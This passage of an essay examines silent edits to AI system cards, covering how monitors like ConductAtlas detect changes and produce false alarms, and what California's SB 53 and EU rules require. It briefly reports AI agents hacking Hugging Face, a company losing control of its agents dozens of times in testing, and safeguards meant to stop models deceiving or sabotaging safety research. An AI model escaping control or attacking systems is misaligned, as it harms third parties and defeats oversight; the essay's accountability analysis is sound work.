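ConductAtlas' *How the archive is captured and verified* describes a similar routine that checks 789 documents from 343 companies and services every day. The service uses SHA-256, a standard type of hash with 64 letters and digits. Two different files will practically never have the same hash, so a match shows that a document hasn't changed without anyone having to read it. A mismatch shows only that something changed, which could be a fixed comma or a deleted chapter.

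A hash doesn't prove where a file came from. Someone could alter a saved card and compute a hash for the altered file. The hash is good evidence only if the person who computed it published it before the dispute or if someone else has a matching copy. ConductAtlas therefore also records a reference to the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of saved web pages, where it can.

Many errors arise when software extracts the text. A web page contains menus and links alongside the document. A PDF stores text as fragments placed at points on a page, so the software must work out where words and sentences end. Ignoring spacing and punctuation removes many trivial differences, but a tool that ignored decimal points would treat 9.8% and 98% as the same score.

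A person has to do the last step because the size of a diff is a poor guide to its importance. The disputed edit to the GPT-4.5 card removed only one sentence, or possibly just part of one.

### Where the old copies come from

Copies in web archives are the most convincing because they are public, dated and held by someone outside the dispute. Coverage is uneven, though. The Astra launch post was saved six times in about three hours, while a little-read card may be saved only once every few months.

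Journalists sometimes have a pre-publication draft, which no web archive can supply. Forlini used one to spot the change to Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score. But a difference between a draft and the published document doesn't establish that anyone revised the document after publication. Other people also have to trust the journalist's account unless the outlet publishes the draft.

Readers' downloads preserve the exact file, including its charts. This is how the first GPT-4.5 card survived. But a download has no independent date, and its owner could have edited it, so two matching copies from unconnected people are much better evidence than one. Some readers convert cards into web pages, which are easier to search than PDFs, as someone did with Anthropic's Fable 5 card. The conversion can introduce mistakes that look like revisions.

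Readers can learn about a change from a news article without returning to the developer's page, even when the article doesn't preserve the document. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Sonnet 5 closes the gap to Opus model series* (2026) includes a July 1 update, from the day after launch, saying that Anthropic had sent the outlet corrected BrowseComp results. The corrected results put Sonnet 5 roughly level with Opus 4.8.

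### Working out when an edit happened

An edit must have happened between the last copy with the old text and the first copy with the new text. For Astra's hallucination rate, those copies date from 3:11 pm and 5:20 pm, 129 minutes apart.

Other evidence may narrow the interval but is usually less reliable than the archive's timestamps. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted the link at 3:50 pm and wrote that there had been "a little snag" in getting the post online. If OpenAI changed the scores when it republished the page, the edit probably came near or after that time, but none of the copies confirms this. Forlini places the 3:11 copy about ten minutes before OpenAI's post on X, but she gives the time of that post as 3:32 pm, which is 21 minutes after the copy.

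A daily check would have produced a misleading history of the Astra post. ConductAtlas (2026) saved its September copies of OpenAI's GPT-5 page a few minutes after midnight UTC, shortly after 8 pm in New York. On that schedule, the first copy of the Astra post would probably have shown a hallucination rate of 2%, and the next day's copy 4.2%. The monitor would have correctly reported that OpenAI raised the published rate after launch, but readers would have taken 2% for the original figure when OpenAI had started with 4.2%.

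A monitor can miss an edit if the developer reverses it before the next check. If checks are *T* hours apart and an edit lasts *d* hours, the chance of catching it is *d*/*T*, provided that *d* is shorter than *T* and the edit happens at a random time. A monitor that checks once a day has a one-in-eight chance of catching an edit that lasts three hours, and checking twice a day raises this to one in four. If the developer restores the same file, the hashes from before and after the edit will match, so the monitor's record will show no change.

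### False alarms

Most of ConductAtlas' alerts about the GPT-5 page have simple causes. On August 21, ConductAtlas' *OpenAI GPT-5 System Card* (2026) reported that OpenAI had removed the title "GPT-5 System Card" from the top of the document, and its diff shows no other change. The service reported the same removal on September 9 and the title's return on September 10. The words "GPT-5 System Card | OpenAI" look like a browser tab label, so the service's software was probably reading the label as part of the document on some days and not on others.

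Other alarms came from a "Keep reading" list at the bottom of the page, where OpenAI links to three recent articles. In the text that ConductAtlas extracts, this list follows the page's last sentence without a break. That sentence is about OpenAI's precautionary approach to biological harm, and the diff marks it as modified whenever a new article appears in the list. In July, ConductAtlas wrote that one new link changed what OpenAI presented as relevant to its "biological-harm risk assessment". In its September 9 record, ConductAtlas listed the biological harm threshold under "Key Clauses Affected", then said that it was unchanged.

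The summaries introduce further errors. They are probably machine-written, since ConductAtlas says that it uses Anthropic's Claude models for analysis. It also says that AI-assisted classification makes mistakes. According to the September 9 summary, OpenAI replaced three linked articles with three different ones, but ConductAtlas' own diff shows that it replaced only two. The third, "An Alien Mind", is in both the old and new lists.

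ConductAtlas's summary of a change to the GPT-5.5 page is more misleading. OpenAI added an article about Astra to the top of a list of links, and the oldest article dropped off the end. On September 4, ConductAtlas wrote that OpenAI had removed links to two articles, including one about the July incident in which OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face, and described the effect as "removing references to specific prior security incidents". The new text in the diff still has the link to the article about the July incident.

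The mistake came from a stray line in the old page, "Your browser does not support the video tag." Because the line ended with a full stop, the software split the list there and treated the rest as a separate sentence. The new page didn't have the line, so the software kept the list in one piece, and the diff marked the separate sentence as removed. Someone who saw only the summary could have accused OpenAI of hiding an embarrassing incident, though anyone who read both columns would have found the Hugging Face link in a few seconds.

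ConductAtlas rated these changes low in severity and called most of them routine. It has also begun to correct its records. On October 8, ConductAtlas' *This record has been withdrawn* (2026) retracted its August 27 alarm about the GPT-5 page, after new extraction software found the same text in both copies. The notice gives a date and a reason but doesn't repeat the withdrawn summary, so it would fail the last of the five questions in the first section unless the linked log preserves the original.

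A more serious problem is that ConductAtlas was monitoring the wrong page. Its diffs compare 13 sentences from a landing page that links to the GPT-5 card, but the card itself is at another address and has roughly 125,000 characters. OpenAI could have rewritten every safety result in the card without the diffs showing any change. ConductAtlas's assurance that the card's "core safety disclosures" were unchanged is therefore justified only for those 13 sentences. A landing page can still be worth monitoring, since the one for GPT-5.5 includes a notice that OpenAI updated the card on April 24, 2026, the day after its publication date, with more information about safeguards.

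ConductAtlas monitored the Claude Sonnet 5 system card and counted 251 modified sentences. Many of these probably differ only because the new changelog and BrowseComp instructions pushed later passages onto new lines and pages. ConductAtlas' *Claude Sonnet 5 System Card* (2026) gives July 14 as the effective date, but Anthropic's changelog entry is dated July 10. A daily check should have found the new file by July 11, so either Anthropic uploaded it after the changelog date or the monitor missed several days.

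Trivial edits can also hide important ones in the same revision. When Anthropic changed the description of the safeguards in the Fable 5 card, it also replaced British spellings with American ones throughout. A diff would list every change from "behaviour" to "behavior" alongside the new description.

### Changes that a diff misses

A text diff can't detect a changed score if the extracted text never included it. One text copy of OpenAI's GPT-5 card has the captions but not the scores for four tables. The tables cover conflicting instructions, malicious instructions hidden in web pages or tool results, and two sets of requests for disallowed content. The copy also lacks the values in three charts about factual errors. The missing scores include the ones that led OpenAI to promise to fix gpt-5-main. If OpenAI revised those scores, copies extracted this way before and after the change could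 still be identical.

A text diff may also miss a change to chart labels if the labels are part of an image. In its June 11 changelog, Anthropic says it corrected "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections of the Fable 5 card. The correction matters because the two versions have different safeguards.

Hashing reveals a replaced chart only in some cases. On a web page, each image is usually a separate file, so a developer can replace a chart without changing the page's own hash. A PDF contains its images, so replacing a chart changes the PDF's hash, but a text diff may then find nothing, and the monitor may dismiss the change as cosmetic. ConductAtlas says it uses a text diff to decide whether a new hash reflects a substantive change, so it could discard a revised chart. Comparing pictures of the pages would reduce this risk.

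Many websites use scripts to load text or interactive charts after the page opens. An archive may save the page's layout without its contents, or a chart without the numbers that appear when a reader points at a bar. ConductAtlas partly solves this problem by running a full browser, but the software still has to click buttons to reveal hidden items. On September 5, for example, ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Safety Standards* (2026) reported that several system cards had disappeared from a list and a "Load more" button had appeared. The cards were probably still behind the button.

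A developer may also publish a revised card at a new address, as Anthropic probably did with Opus 4.6. A monitor that checks only the old address will miss the revision, because the old file's hash will still match. It's safer to watch both the card and the page that links to it.

### Other monitoring projects

Most other monitors cover policies or terms of service. Open Terms Archive has checked 56 documents from 12 generative AI services twice a day since November 11, 2025. Its server is in Bremen, Germany, so it could receive a different regional version of a page than American readers do. These systems need repairs when websites change, so the project asks volunteers to help restore documents it can no longer track.

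The Midas Project, a watchdog group, runs a dashboard called Watchtower that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and apparent violations of them (Gallagher, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*). Some of these cases can be found without an old copy of the document. In the introduction to its GPT-5.3-Codex safety report, for example, OpenAI says it is activating the safeguards associated with the model's cybersecurity rating, but on page 29 it acknowledges that its measures may not appear to meet the required standard. Anyone could find this discrepancy by comparing the whole report with OpenAI's safety policy.

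Monitoring a card for edits does not reveal when a developer changes the model without updating the card. In February 2026, Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson said that the mode ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro model and that the existing evaluations applied. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own card, and Gallagher infers that the updated mode had been running on the new model. If so, the card available to readers was outdated for a week.

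### Why the known cases don't give a rate

The best-documented revisions were to the o1 and GPT-4.5 cards and the Astra launch post, and all three launches attracted unusual attention. A similar edit to a less popular model's card six months after release could easily go unnoticed.

Developers that publish more also give outsiders more to compare. The comparison of Anthropic's cards by Simula, for instance, can show how the company's reporting changed between models, though not whether it revised any one card. A developer that publishes no card, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1, can't be caught revising it. The number of known cases therefore depends on how much a company publishes and how closely people watch it, as in this invented example:

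| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Silent revisions | 5 | 20 |
| Share that outsiders notice | 80% | 10% |
| Known cases | 4 | 2 |

Developer A has twice as many known cases even though Developer B made four times as many silent revisions.

Counting automated alarms would be no better, because it would give GPT-5's card at least twelve revisions in less than two months, even though ConductAtlas had compared only the card's landing page. Counting altered sentences would make the Sonnet 5 update look enormous and would miss a swapped chart entirely.

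To estimate how often system cards are silently revised, researchers would have to choose a set of cards before knowing which ones had changed. They would save every official copy on release day, including the charts, and check them all for changes on the same schedule. Two people could then independently judge whether each change was substantive and whether it was disclosed in the document, without seeing the developer's name where possible.

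The sample would also have to be fairly large. If researchers followed 30 cards for six months and found no silent revisions, the true share of cards with one could still be as high as about 10%. By a standard approximation, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is about 3/*n* when none of *n* independent cases shows an event. The limit would be higher if the researchers missed some revisions, such as edits that developers reversed between checks.

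## What changing documents mean for holding developers to account

California requires large AI developers to explain material changes to their general safety frameworks, but not changes to a risk score in a system card. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models asks for a changelog in a comparable report, but the developer sends that report to a regulator and doesn't have to publish it in full. The public still depends on the developer, or on someone's saved copy, to find out what a card said when the model came out.

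### Why an accurate edit can still do harm

The argument against unrecorded changes has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People can hold a developer to a claim only if they can show what it claimed and when.
2. A developer that changes a document on its own website without notice removes the public proof of its earlier claim.
3. Unrecorded changes therefore weaken accountability, even if every change makes the text more accurate.

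A customer choosing a model today needs the best current figures, while someone asking whether the developer should have released the model needs the figures the developer had at the time. Suppose a card says that a model helped with 10% of dangerous requests, and the developer later finds that the true figure is 30%. If it silently corrects the number, customers will be better informed, but anyone who later examines the release will assume that the developer knew about the 30% and went ahead anyway, when it had made an honest mistake.

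California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows why the first premise matters. The state sued in November 2026 over the July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI repeatedly gave the public misleading assurances that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments. To prove this, the state must establish what OpenAI said before the attack, even though the suit is not about edited documents.

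In *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability*, Samadi (2026) describes how a developer links a test result to a risk category, compares it with a threshold and uses it to justify a release. He argues that a card supports accountability when readers can follow these steps. Editing one step can leave the others out of date, as when a new score appears above a conclusion based on the old one. Samadi also notes that OpenAI's move from fixed PDFs to web pages makes its cards easier to navigate but raises questions about how to preserve earlier claims.

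The second premise is slightly too strong, because a silent revision rarely destroys every copy of the old text. It does remove the copy that the developer would find hardest to dispute, so outsiders have to find another.

### Archives, regulators and the fear of punishing corrections

Web archives and readers' downloads are better as a check on a developer's own record than as a replacement for it. They preserved the first GPT-4.5 card and the Astra launch post, but their coverage of less popular cards is patchy. Even when a good archived copy exists, the developer can say that the text was a draft that got out early. It can't easily say that if it lists the old file as version 1.

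Another objection is that regulators can hold or demand private copies. California's SB 53 does create a private channel. According to the unofficial copy of the act in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services, every three months by default, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models inside the company. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and they are not copies of old system cards.

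Private access can reveal information that no card contains. The state says in its complaint that OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's Office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But the state also says that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with a "smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports the office's claim that OpenAI had left detailed questions unanswered. OpenAI disputes that it was uncooperative. A spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had engaged constructively with the office and had published detailed technical and independent reports (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

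If the state is right, even an investigator with subpoena power may have to work partly from public documents. A regulator also has to know that a document was revised before it can ask for the earlier version. An employee could tell the regulator, since SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing critical safety risks if they report a violation of the act or a serious danger. But a silent edit may be neither, so the protection might not apply.

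The strongest objection to punishing edits is that it would discourage developers from correcting mistakes. An invented example shows when this is true. Suppose a developer discovers that it has published a score that is too favourable. Correcting the score openly would bring 5 units of bad publicity. If the developer corrects it silently or leaves it uncorrected, and outsiders expose this, the bad publicity would be 50 units.

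| Choice | Chance of exposure | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the score openly | Not applicable | 5 |
| Correct it silently | 20% | 10 |
| Leave the wrong score | 5% | 2.5 |

Leaving the wrong score in place gives the developer the smallest expected loss, and a heavier penalty for silent edits would not change that. The objection therefore holds for a rule that penalizes only silent edits. A better rule would also require developers to correct material errors they know about, though it need not punish the original mistake. If that raised the loss for an exposed error from 50 to 150, leaving the error in place would have an expected loss of 7.5, and an open correction would have the smallest expected loss.

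### What SB 53 requires

The laws can be compared on three points: whether a developer must correct a published report, whether it must disclose the change, and whether it must keep the earlier version.

Changes to published documents matter a great deal in California because the state relies on those documents to hold developers to account. According to a committee analysis for the California Assembly, SB 53 is "very light-touch" and uses transparency to ensure safety and accountability. The act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its stricter duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

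For the safety framework, the act answers the first two questions fairly well. A large developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". The 30-day rule on material modifications covers disclosure, but the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the act doesn't define "material modification". The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update three of the act's definitions, but this term is not among them. The act also doesn't require the developer to keep the old framework.

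A developer that substantially changes a model must publish a new transparency report, such as a system card, although each large developer describes in its own framework how it decides when a model has changed enough. The act doesn't expressly require developers to correct an existing report, announce an edit or keep the previous text, and it doesn't specify how long a report must stay online.

The Attorney General could argue that the act implies a duty to correct. The legislature's stated purpose includes giving the public "timely and accurate information", and the act requires courts to interpret it liberally. However, the legislature wrote a rule about modifying frameworks but not one about modifying transparency reports, which suggests that it didn't intend the same duty to apply to both.

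The ban on false statements closes part of the gap. A developer must not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, whether in a card, a launch post or anywhere else. A large developer also must not mislead people about its compliance with its framework. The ban excludes statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances, which protects many honest mistakes at launch. It is less clear whether a developer makes the statement again if it discovers a mistake and leaves it on its website.

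Most silent revisions would not break this ban, because replacing a wrong score with a correct one makes the statement true. The corrected page could still be misleading if it kept the launch date and implied that the developer had known the new score from the start. The ban usually wouldn't cover changes to ordinary benchmark results, such as Astra's hallucination rates, because they don't concern catastrophic risk.

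SB 53 has one rule about keeping text that the public can't see, and it covers redactions. A developer may redact a required document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. It must describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. If a developer removed a working jailbreak from a card after publication, a court might well treat the deletion as a redaction. But a developer that corrected a reported figure from 10% to 30% would not be redacting anything, so this rule would not require it to keep the original figure.

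The act makes corrections optional even for incident reports, which developers send confidentially to the state. A developer that learns more after filing its initial report "may file an amended report".

### New York, the EU and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The bill lawmakers first passed in June 2025 had a clearer rule on old versions than California's SB 53. It would have required large developers to keep both an unredacted copy of their safety protocol, with the dates of any revisions, and detailed records of their tests for as long as the model was deployed plus five years. Later amendments brought the act much closer to SB 53, so the final law probably leaves a similar gap for edits to a model's public report.

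The EU relies more on records for authorities. Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep their technical documentation up to date, including evaluation results, and to provide it to the EU's AI Office on request. The Code of Practice, which developers can sign voluntarily to show that they comply, also requires signatories to keep earlier versions of this documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market.

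For the most powerful models, signatories also write a safety report for the AI Office. They must update it if they have reason to believe that something has materially undermined their case that the model's risks are acceptable. The updated report includes a changelog with a version number, the date, and an explanation of how and why the text changed. This is close to the record Sidhpurwala and colleagues want in system cards. But signatories publish only a summary of the report, and only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. A developer can therefore give the AI Office a complete history of changes to its safety report while silently revising the system card on its website.

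| Document | Must the developer correct it? | Must it disclose the change? | Must it keep the earlier version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework, SB 53 | Yearly review, with updates as appropriate | Yes, publicly, if the change is material | No |
| Transparency report or system card, SB 53 | No express duty | No | No, except for redacted information |
| Technical documentation, EU | Yes | To the AI Office on request | Yes, for ten years under the Code |
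| Safety report, EU Code | Yes, if the case for acceptable risk is materially undermined | Yes, to the AI Office, with a changelog | Yes, for ten years |

Illinois's SB 315 deals with audits, which could also help because an auditor could compare a developer's internal results with each published version of its card. Much depends on what the auditor has to check. Another California Assembly analysis describes a draft of SB 53 that would have required annual outside audits from 2030, to give an auditing industry time to develop. Those audits would have assessed whether developers complied with their own safety protocols. An auditor could do that without noticing that somebody had changed a score in the card, unless the protocol said how to handle corrections. The enacted version has no audit requirement.

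### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, an early dispute under SB 53 depended on the exact wording of a card and a framework. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project accused the company of releasing the model without the safeguards its framework required. These are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so the alleged failure would violate state law as well as OpenAI's own commitment.

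OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the model's card. According to the card, the extra safeguards were needed only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI said its tests and internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. But it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests.

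The Midas Project answered that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked this ability, since a less advanced predecessor had topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, had read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

Anthropic's change to its CB-2 threshold raised the same question of whether a developer had clarified a rule or revised it. For OpenAI, the answer depends on how its framework treated a model that has dangerous hacking skills but can't work alone for long. If the framework required the extra safeguards for that model and the system card did not, the card narrowed the framework. In that case, OpenAI should have published a modified framework with a justification, and changing it after the release would not have settled whether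 OpenAI had complied on launch day. If the framework could reasonably be read either way, OpenAI has a much better defence.

Part of the difficulty is that OpenAI worded its *Preparedness Framework* like a company plan. The company says the framework sets out "the kinds of safeguards we expect to need". That wording suits a voluntary policy, but it is hard to enforce as a legal duty.

In the introduction to its *GPT-5.3-Codex* card, OpenAI says it is treating the model as High but has no definitive evidence that the model reaches the threshold. Nolan reports that Sam Altman called GPT-5.3-Codex the first model to hit the high category. If OpenAI later replaced "treating" with a statement that the model had reached the threshold, the edit would look minor, but it would strengthen the case that the framework's duties applied.

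A version history would protect OpenAI here as well as its critics. OpenAI's defence is stronger if the card included "in conjunction with" on launch day than if the phrase appeared only after the complaint. Nolan describes the phrase as part of the report released with the model, which supports OpenAI. Without such an account or a saved copy, readers would have to trust the company about the original wording.

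*Fortune* also revised Nolan's article after publishing it. In a dated note, the outlet said it had moved OpenAI's denial higher, changed the headline to make clear that OpenAI disputed the allegation, and clarified the purpose of the statement in the card. The article's web address still contains "openai violated californias ai safety law", probably from the first headline. Someone who had quoted that headline could learn from the note why it had changed.

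The complaint has no known public outcome. The Attorney General's Office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation.

### Enforcement and proposed changes

California has since acted against OpenAI, but mainly under laws other than SB 53. The California Attorney General's office said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with state law in general while investigating the Hugging Face incident. Its November suit then relied on the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, and the complaint's title page does not cite SB 53.

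The choice of law affects the penalty and the kinds of statements that can be challenged. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant, along with any profits from the alleged misconduct. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, but the unfair-competition law covers misleading business practices in general, so it could apply to an altered benchmark score unrelated to catastrophic risk. By mid-November, no court had ruled on the state's claims.

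Only the Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53, so private groups have to use other laws. Four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the unfair-competition law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks court orders rather than damages.

SB 53 may also change. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state in August to strengthen it. But President Trump signed an order in 2025 aimed at blocking state laws on AI safety, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. A short amendment could close the gap for system cards by extending the law's existing rule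 on framework changes to transparency reports.

### A risk score raised a week after launch

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in annual revenue releases a model in California, New York and the EU on March 1, 2027. The developer's framework requires extra safeguards for any released model that scores 50% or more on a test of its ability to help with biological weapons. The model's system card reports 46%, so the developer releases it without those safeguards. On March 8 the developer finds a grading error and replaces the card with one that reports 54%. The model is the same, the new card is still dated March 1, and the developer adds no notice of the correction.

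In California, the developer met its duty to publish the assessment and its result at launch. The 46% figure was false, but the developer has a good defence if it took reasonable care. SB 53 doesn't expressly require the developer to correct the figure, announce the correction or keep the old card. The framework is a bigger problem, because the developer released a model above the threshold without the safeguards. The good-faith exception covers statements, not failures to follow a framework, so the Attorney General could seek a penalty even for the first week. From March 8 the developer also knows about the problem, and each further day without the safeguards is harder to defend.

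Overwriting the card also hid the developer's best public evidence that it made an honest mistake. A reader of the new card sees a score of 54% and a release date of March 1, and may conclude that the developer knowingly ignored its own limit.

The developer could try to solve its problem by raising the threshold to 60%. That would almost certainly be a material modification of the framework, so California law would require the developer to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The law would not require an explanation for changing the score.

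New York's law would be in force by then. If it follows California's on this point, the developer would again be accountable for the missing safeguards but not for the missing notice.

In the EU, the developer would have to update its technical documentation with the new score. If it had signed the Code, it would also keep the version with the 46% score. A score above its own threshold would very probably undermine its case that the risk was acceptable, so it would have to revise its safety report and explain the change to the AI Office in the changelog. It would have to publish an updated summary only if that was necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

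In an audit of the kind California once considered, the auditor would check whether the developer had followed its framework. The auditor would find a model that scored 54% and had no extra safeguards, and would need the earlier card or the internal test records to understand why.

If the corrected score is instead 49%, the developer has still followed its framework and SB 53 requires nothing further, even though the model is now one point from the threshold rather than four. In the EU, the developer would still have to update its documentation, but it could reasonably argue that its case for release still held and that the safety report needed no new entry. A customer who had chosen the model partly for its safety margin would have no right under SB 53 to be told that most of that margin was gone.

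## What changing documents mean for citation and research

A citation is supposed to lead readers to the text the author used. Journals and preprint repositories make this possible by keeping published texts fixed, but a citation to a system card usually leads to whatever is on the developer's website today. The citation "OpenAI, o1 System Card, 2024" could refer to any of at least four documents. Authors can avoid this confusion by stating which copy and checkpoint they mean, but an outdated score is much harder to correct once other papers have copied it.

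### How scholarly publishing keeps a text stable

A journal article has a version of record, the fixed text that the publisher treats as authoritative and that citations refer to. It usually has a Digital Object Identifier (DOI), a permanent code that leads to the article even if its web address changes. Klein, Van de Sompel and colleagues (2014) write in *Scholarly Context Not Found* that content drift, in which the content at a cited address changes, is hardly a concern for journal articles because they are fixed, especially as PDFs. Archives such as Portico also keep copies in case a publisher's site disappears.

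Neither the PDF format nor a DOI keeps an article's text fixed. OpenAI's first GPT-4.5 card was a PDF, and the company replaced it within hours. A DOI only leads to whatever the publisher keeps there. *Scholarly Context Adrift* (Jones, Van de Sompel and colleagues, 2016) points out that the system depends on publishers, who have a strong incentive to keep links working because they want people to use their collections. The owners of other websites typically have no such incentive. An AI developer is somewhere in between, since it wants links to its card to work but gains little from keeping the old text.

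When a journal finds a mistake, it normally publishes a separate notice. The paper by Jones and colleagues received one, a *Correction* (2017) with its own DOI, 54 days after publication. The notice gives the right affiliation for two of the authors but not the wrong one it replaces. The copy of the article in PubMed Central, a public archive of biomedical papers, already has the right affiliation, so a reader with both documents can't tell what the original mistake was. That omission is harmless here, but it would matter in a correction to a result.

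A publisher can also mark an article that it has withdrawn. *Academ-AI* lists the same medical case report twice in its references, once under the original title and once with "REMOVED" before the title. Preprint repositories use numbered versions instead. On arXiv, an address that ends in a version number always opens that version, while an address without one opens the latest.

Journals sometimes break their own rules, as when a publisher deleted "Regenerate response" from an article without naming the change. *Academ-AI* cites a paper on such "stealth corrections" in the scientific literature by Aquarius and colleagues, who include *Academ-AI*'s own author. The paper's title calls these corrections a threat to scientific integrity. *Academ-AI* argues that journals must issue formal corrections when they discover undeclared AI use after publication.

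Peer review therefore doesn't prevent silent revisions, but journals at least have a norm against them, so showing that a journal changed a result without notice is enough to show that it did something wrong. A critic of an AI developer must first argue that the developer owed readers a notice.

### How often cited web pages change

Klein and colleagues extracted more than a million links to ordinary web pages from scientific articles published between 1997 and 2012, drawn from arXiv, PubMed Central and the publisher Elsevier. They counted an article as affected by "reference rot" if at least one of its links was dead or had no archived snapshot from within 14 days of the article's publication. Extrapolating from the Elsevier articles, they estimated that one in five scientific articles was affected. Among articles that linked to web pages, the share was seven in ten.

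These figures partly measure how well archives covered the web. An article counted as affected if any page it linked to had no timely snapshot, even if all its links worked and none of the pages had changed. Of the 4,938 Elsevier articles from 2004 that linked to web pages, 3,326 were affected. Of those, 2,791 had a dead link, and the other 535 counted only because a snapshot was missing.

Jones and colleagues used the same 1,059,742 links to measure content drift directly. For each link, they searched 19 web archives for the last snapshot before the article's publication and the first one after it. If the two had the same text according to four measures of similarity, the researchers assumed that the author had seen that text too. This gave them a reliable old copy for about 30% of the links. In August 2015, they compared the old copies with the live pages. Leaving out a few thousand links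 that caused processing errors, the results were:

| Cited page in August 2015 | Links | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Online, but with changed text | 184,065 | 59.7% |
| No longer available | 67,071 | 21.8% |
| Online, with unchanged text | 57,026 | 18.5% |

Among the pages still online, 76% had changed, counting any measurable difference in the text. Under a looser standard, a page was stable if its similarity score stayed above 80 out of 100. For articles from 2012, about 60% of the links in the Elsevier and PubMed Central collections met that standard three years later, as did about 70% of those in the arXiv collection.

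The looser standard would work poorly for system cards. Two of the four measures depend only on which characters appear in a text. The researchers give the example of "birds eat cats" and "cats eat birds", which get a perfect score on both. A long card already contains every digit, so changing a risk score from 13% to 25% would not affect these two measures. The other two might fall slightly, but the average would stay close to 100, and the page would count as stable.

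The 76% figure is not an estimate of how often developers change system cards. About a third of the links in the study led to a website's front page, which its owner expects to update. The most common was the home page of R, a statistical programming language. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that drift may matter less for such links than for links to specific content. They also describe an earlier study of US Supreme Court opinions, in which people judged whether each linked page still had the material the court had cited. By 2014, about half of the pages did not. However, Jones and colleagues' own method left out pages that changed around the time the citing article was published, so it probably missed some of the least stable ones.

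Both groups of researchers note that a changed page can be worse than a dead link. A reader who gets an error message knows that the source is missing, but one who finds a working page with the right title has no reason to suspect that the citing author read a different version.

### What "OpenAI, o1 System Card, 2024" could mean

*ARES* (2025), a paper about reasoning models that work with images and text, cites a system card by listing OpenAI and many individual authors, the title, the year and an arXiv address without a version number. Even Sidhpurwala and colleagues, who want every system card to have a version history, cite OpenAI's GPT-5 card in a footnote with only a file address, which includes the model's name but no date.

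Suppose a paper cites "OpenAI, o1 System Card, 2024" for the claim that o1 solved 13% of collegiate-level hacking challenges. The citation fits four documents:

| Document | Models covered | Information about the model behind the 13% score |
|---|---|---|
| Card of September 2024 | o1-preview and o1-mini | None, because OpenAI had not yet released o1 |
| PDF of December 5, 2024 | o1 | One sentence, two pages before the score, that calls it "near-final" |
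| Later web page | o1 | The name of the checkpoint, o1-near-final-checkpoint |
| arXiv deposit | o1 | Depends on the version, which the citation doesn't give |

The September card belongs on the list because OpenAI's December PDF links to it under two file names, one with "o1-preview" and the other with just "o1". Both names include the date September 17, but OpenAI gives September 12 as the original publication date, so there may have been an earlier file.

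A reader who has only the December PDF could easily reach two wrong conclusions. The first is that the released model solves 13% of these challenges. OpenAI has not published a score for that model, which may well have done better because it was better at following instructions. The second is that OpenAI's finished model was worse at hacking than its preview, which scored 25% according to the same paragraph.

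That comparison may not involve models at the same stage of development. In a note on the persuasion tests on the web page, OpenAI says the o1-preview results in the December card come from the checkpoint it deployed, while the September results came from a near-final one. If this is also true of the hacking tests, OpenAI was comparing an unfinished o1 with a finished o1-preview. OpenAI also says it updated its method for the hacking tests, so the results differ slightly from those in the September card. A researcher who took o1-preview's score from the September card and o1's from the December card would therefore also be comparing scores produced by different methods.

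Checking the number against the later web page would not reveal the problem, because the score there is still 13% and only the description of the tested model is different. The StrongReject score for o1-preview, however, differs between copies, so two papers with identical citations could both copy their source correctly and still disagree about whether o1 was easier to jailbreak than its preview.

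### A citation that identifies the copy

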